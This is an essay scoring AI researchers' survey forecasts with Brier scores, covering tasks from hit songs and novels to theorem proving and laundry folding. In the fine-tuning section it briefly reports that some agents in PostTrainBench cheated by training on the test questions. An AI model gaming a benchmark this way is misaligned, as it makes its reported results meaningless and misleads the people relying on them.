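A single outcome also can't prove a 50% forecast wrong, since the forecaster gave both outcomes the same odds. Judging whether the probabilities were accurate requires scoring many forecasts together.

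The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between each forecast's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, because the gap is 0.5 in both cases. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does.

### How the 2016 forecasts scored

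The 2023 forecasts are too recent to score fully, but the 2016 ones are old enough. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, a 2023 blog post from the research group Rethink Priorities, covers all 32 tasks in that survey. It compares the median answers from the fixed-probabilities framing with what AI had publicly accomplished by February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The forecasts were for five and a half years, and the extra year gave labs time to build whatever had become feasible. By the post's count, AI had done ten tasks, compared with about nine implied by the forecasts.

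The Brier score was 0.21. It was 0.19 before the author changed the judgments about StarCraft and explaining moves in a game. The researchers would have scored 0.26 if they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every task 1.5 times sooner. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come first.

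The author concludes that the researchers did "a fairly good job", but a simple comparison makes the result look weaker. Giving every task the same 31% chance would have scored about 0.215, almost the same as the researchers' forecasts. That method has a large advantage, since it requires knowing in advance that about ten of the 32 tasks would be done. Still, the researchers' views on individual tasks improved their score very little compared with using the right overall rate.

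The scoring method also put the forecasts at a disadvantage. If the median answers gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, the author scored it as 10% from year three until year ten. Only eight of the 32 forecasts were at 50% or higher, too few to show whether such forecasts come true about half the time.

More of the 2016 forecasts came due in the summer of 2026, ten years after they were made. One was for a Top 40 song, and the median answer depended on how the question was framed. Respondents who gave a number of years put a 50% chance at a median of ten years, while those who gave a probability put the ten-year chance at a median of 27.5%. The 50% answer scores 0.25 whatever happened. The 27.5% answer scores 0.08 if no lab could make such a song by then, and 0.53 if one could.

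### Tasks that AI could already do

The Rethink Priorities post lists ten tasks as done by February 2023, including transcribing speech, writing simple Python code, answering factual questions and winning at poker. Eight months later, AI Impacts asked researchers when those tasks would become feasible, and published a future date for each.

Each fitted curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey, so the aggregate forecast can only reach 50% at a later date. The earliest date in the fixed-years framing was 2033, so someone who thought AI could already write Python code could only answer 100%, the same as someone who expected it in 2030.

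*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses two of these tasks as evidence that experts underestimate AI. Researchers had predicted that AI would take years to write a good high school history essay or to beat an expert at answering easily searchable questions, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. That is a fair criticism of the 2022 survey, which closed before ChatGPT came out. By October 2023 both systems were in wide use, so the 2023 survey's dates are better evidence about the questionnaire, or about how strictly people read the tasks, than about the future.

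Whether AI can do the essay task depends on how strictly the criteria are applied. The essay must earn a high grade and pass plagiarism detectors. The Rethink Priorities author had marked the task as not done, and a reader objected. The author then asked ChatGPT for 1,200 words on the survey's own example, how the whaling industry affected the industrial revolution, and sent the result to a history teacher, who gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high grade. After GPT-4 came out, the author thought it probably met the standard.

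AI Impacts explains that Grace and colleagues kept these tasks because almost identical questions let them report accurately how opinion changes over time. That is sensible for comparing surveys, but it inflates the headline count. None of the ten finished tasks is among the six slow ones, so excluding those ten lowers the count from 33 out of 39 (85%) to 23 out of 29 (79%).

### The song and the bestseller

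Imitating a particular artist and producing a hit are separate tasks in the survey, and most public evidence doesn't quite fit either. In November 2025, the streaming service Deezer and the polling firm Ipsos published a listening test of 9,000 people in eight countries and reported that 97% could not tell fully AI-generated music from human music. But these were ordinary listeners hearing unfamiliar songs. The AI Impacts imitation task requires experienced listeners to mistake the song for a new one by an artist such as Taylor Swift.

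The best-known imitation, "Heart on My Sleeve", appeared in April 2023, six months before the survey. It seemed to feature Drake and the Weeknd, but a person had written and sung it and used AI only to change the voice. Music generators can now produce whole songs. A rich lab could probably combine voice imitation with song generation to do the task, though no lab wants to risk a lawsuit by demonstrating it.

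"Walk My Walk" by the AI-generated act Breaking Rust topped Billboard's Country Digital Song Sales chart in November 2025. That chart counts paid downloads, which few people still buy, so a song can top it with a few thousand sales. Reaching the US Top 40 takes far more listeners.

Whether AI can write a bestseller is harder to judge. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared passages of up to 450 words that trained writers and AI models wrote in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers didn't know who had written each passage. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writing when the AI worked from prompts alone, but they preferred the AI's writing when the model had been fine-tuned on an author's complete works.

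AI could write a page or two that experts preferred to a trained writer's imitation. A novel is around 200 times as long and needs a coherent plot. The task also allows a short story, which would be much easier because it's shorter, but single short stories rarely become bestsellers, so it's unclear what "good enough" would mean for one. High sales wouldn't show that an AI novel was good enough either, since people might buy it out of curiosity.

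### Fine-tuning and the payment site

Fine-tuning is the clearest success among the four tasks the press made famous. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), Rank and colleagues gave AI agents ten hours on one graphics processor to raise a small open model's score on a chosen benchmark, without human help. The agents raised scores, though usually by less than the models' own developers had. Some cheated, for instance by training on the test questions, which would make a higher score meaningless. But the legitimate improvements meet the survey's description, which sets no minimum gain.

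Building the payment site is routine for 2026 coding agents, which can write the pages and server software and connect them to a payment company's system. Only the security remains in doubt, because a site can take payments correctly in a demonstration and still have a flaw that exposes customers' card details. A proper test would have to include people trying to break in.

### The mathematics tasks

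On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which the survey used as its example of long-unsolved problems. Romero's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library, endorsed the proof the day after the announcement, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

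If the 2023 aggregate forecast followed an exponential curve with a 50% chance after 27 years, it gave such a result about an 8% chance by November 2026. One event with an 8% chance doesn't refute the forecast, since a list of 39 tasks should produce a few surprises. If the proof counts, though, the forecast gets a poor Brier score on that task, about 0.85.

The task allows no human input beyond the initial instructions, so whether the proof counts depends on what the human did. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes Alpöge as having found the proof "working with Claude". MoveTheNeedle.news reports that, by Alpöge's account, he steered the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one in which two ideas could perhaps be combined, and Claude supplied a key suggestion near the end. Because this was a collaboration,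 the proof does not meet the task's strict wording.

Some coverage left out the collaboration. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026) credits only AI in its headline. The Korea Daily's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that AI solved the problem after a high school dropout typed three words into Claude. Alpöge's own account doesn't fit that story, under which the proof would easily pass the test of no further human input. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* uses the more accurate phrase "AI-assisted mathematics".

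Besides the Riemann proof, there is an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). The conjecture dates from 2002 and implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate solutions is prohibitively hard. It isn't a Millennium Prize problem, but the task also covers other long-standing problems. Given both results, a leading lab could very likely build a system within a year that solved some such problem alone. The task is therefore probably feasible even if the Riemann proof doesn't qualify.

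The full description of proving theorems fit for top journals includes conditions that the famous proofs don't meet, though the task sounds easier and the forecast put it five years earlier. The AI has to prove such theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also come up with them, but people proposed both the Riemann hypothesis and the Unique Games Conjecture.

The result may also fall short of "publishable". Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Romero quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". An earlier result, the AI's proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, comes closer to a normal paper. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs.

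In the journal version, Grace and colleagues remark that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could develop publishable theorems or solve a long-standing problem. The 20-year gap is correct for the long-standing problem (2050, against about 2030 for the bestseller), but the gap for the theorems (2045) is 15 years. They presented the remark as continuing a pattern in which AI did better at language than at mathematics, though they also noted that DeepMind's AlphaProof had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Two years later the expected order has more or less reversed, since a Millennium Prize problem has been solved and it is still doubtful whether AI can write a bestseller.

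Other experts still disagreed shortly before the proof. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 panel on whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at around 81% or higher, and another quarter put it at 30% or lower. If an AI-assisted proof counts, an 81% forecast has a Brier score of 0.04 and a 30% forecast has a score of 0.49, where lower is better.

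### Research papers and physical work

By 2025, AI had partly managed both of the survey's machine learning paper tasks, writing a paper and replicating one. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada et al., 2025) reports that three AI-written papers were submitted to a workshop at ICLR, one of the field's main conferences, and one scored high enough for acceptance. This falls short of the survey's task, which calls for a high-quality paper, because workshops have lower standards than the conference. *PaperBench* (Starace et al., 2025) found that the best agent tested earned 21% of the available marks for reproducing recent papers from scratch. Agents have improved greatly since then, so 21% is a minimum for 2026.

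It is hard to judge whether AI in 2026 can work out a virtual world's equations. Programs have long been able to recover equations from tables of measurements, but for this task the AI has to gather its own data by spending time in the world.

According to the medians in the Rethink Priorities post, researchers in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of folding laundry within five and a half years and of proving top-level theorems within 50 years. AI is now proving theorems at that level but has only partly succeeded at folding laundry. In 2024 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot taking clothes out of a dryer and folding them, but it was slower than a person and so fell short of the survey's standard.

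House wiring is harder still because every house is different, much of the work is inside walls, and a mistake can start a fire. No lab seems to have shown a robot doing the whole job. The forecast of 2040 for this task looks much less pessimistic than the forecasts for mathematics.

### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024. In October 2025 it still listed the results as "coming soon", but it has since published them as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. "Sooner" refers to the overall direction of the forecasts, and AI Impacts gives no dates for individual tasks in its overview.

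The one task date in wider circulation moved later instead. Todd's figure from the 2024 survey for solving a famous open mathematics problem is about 2054, compared with 2050 in the 2023 survey. The two may not be fully comparable, because Todd describes a median and the 2050 date comes from averaged curves. If they are, researchers pushed the date back four years, and the Riemann proof came less than two years later.
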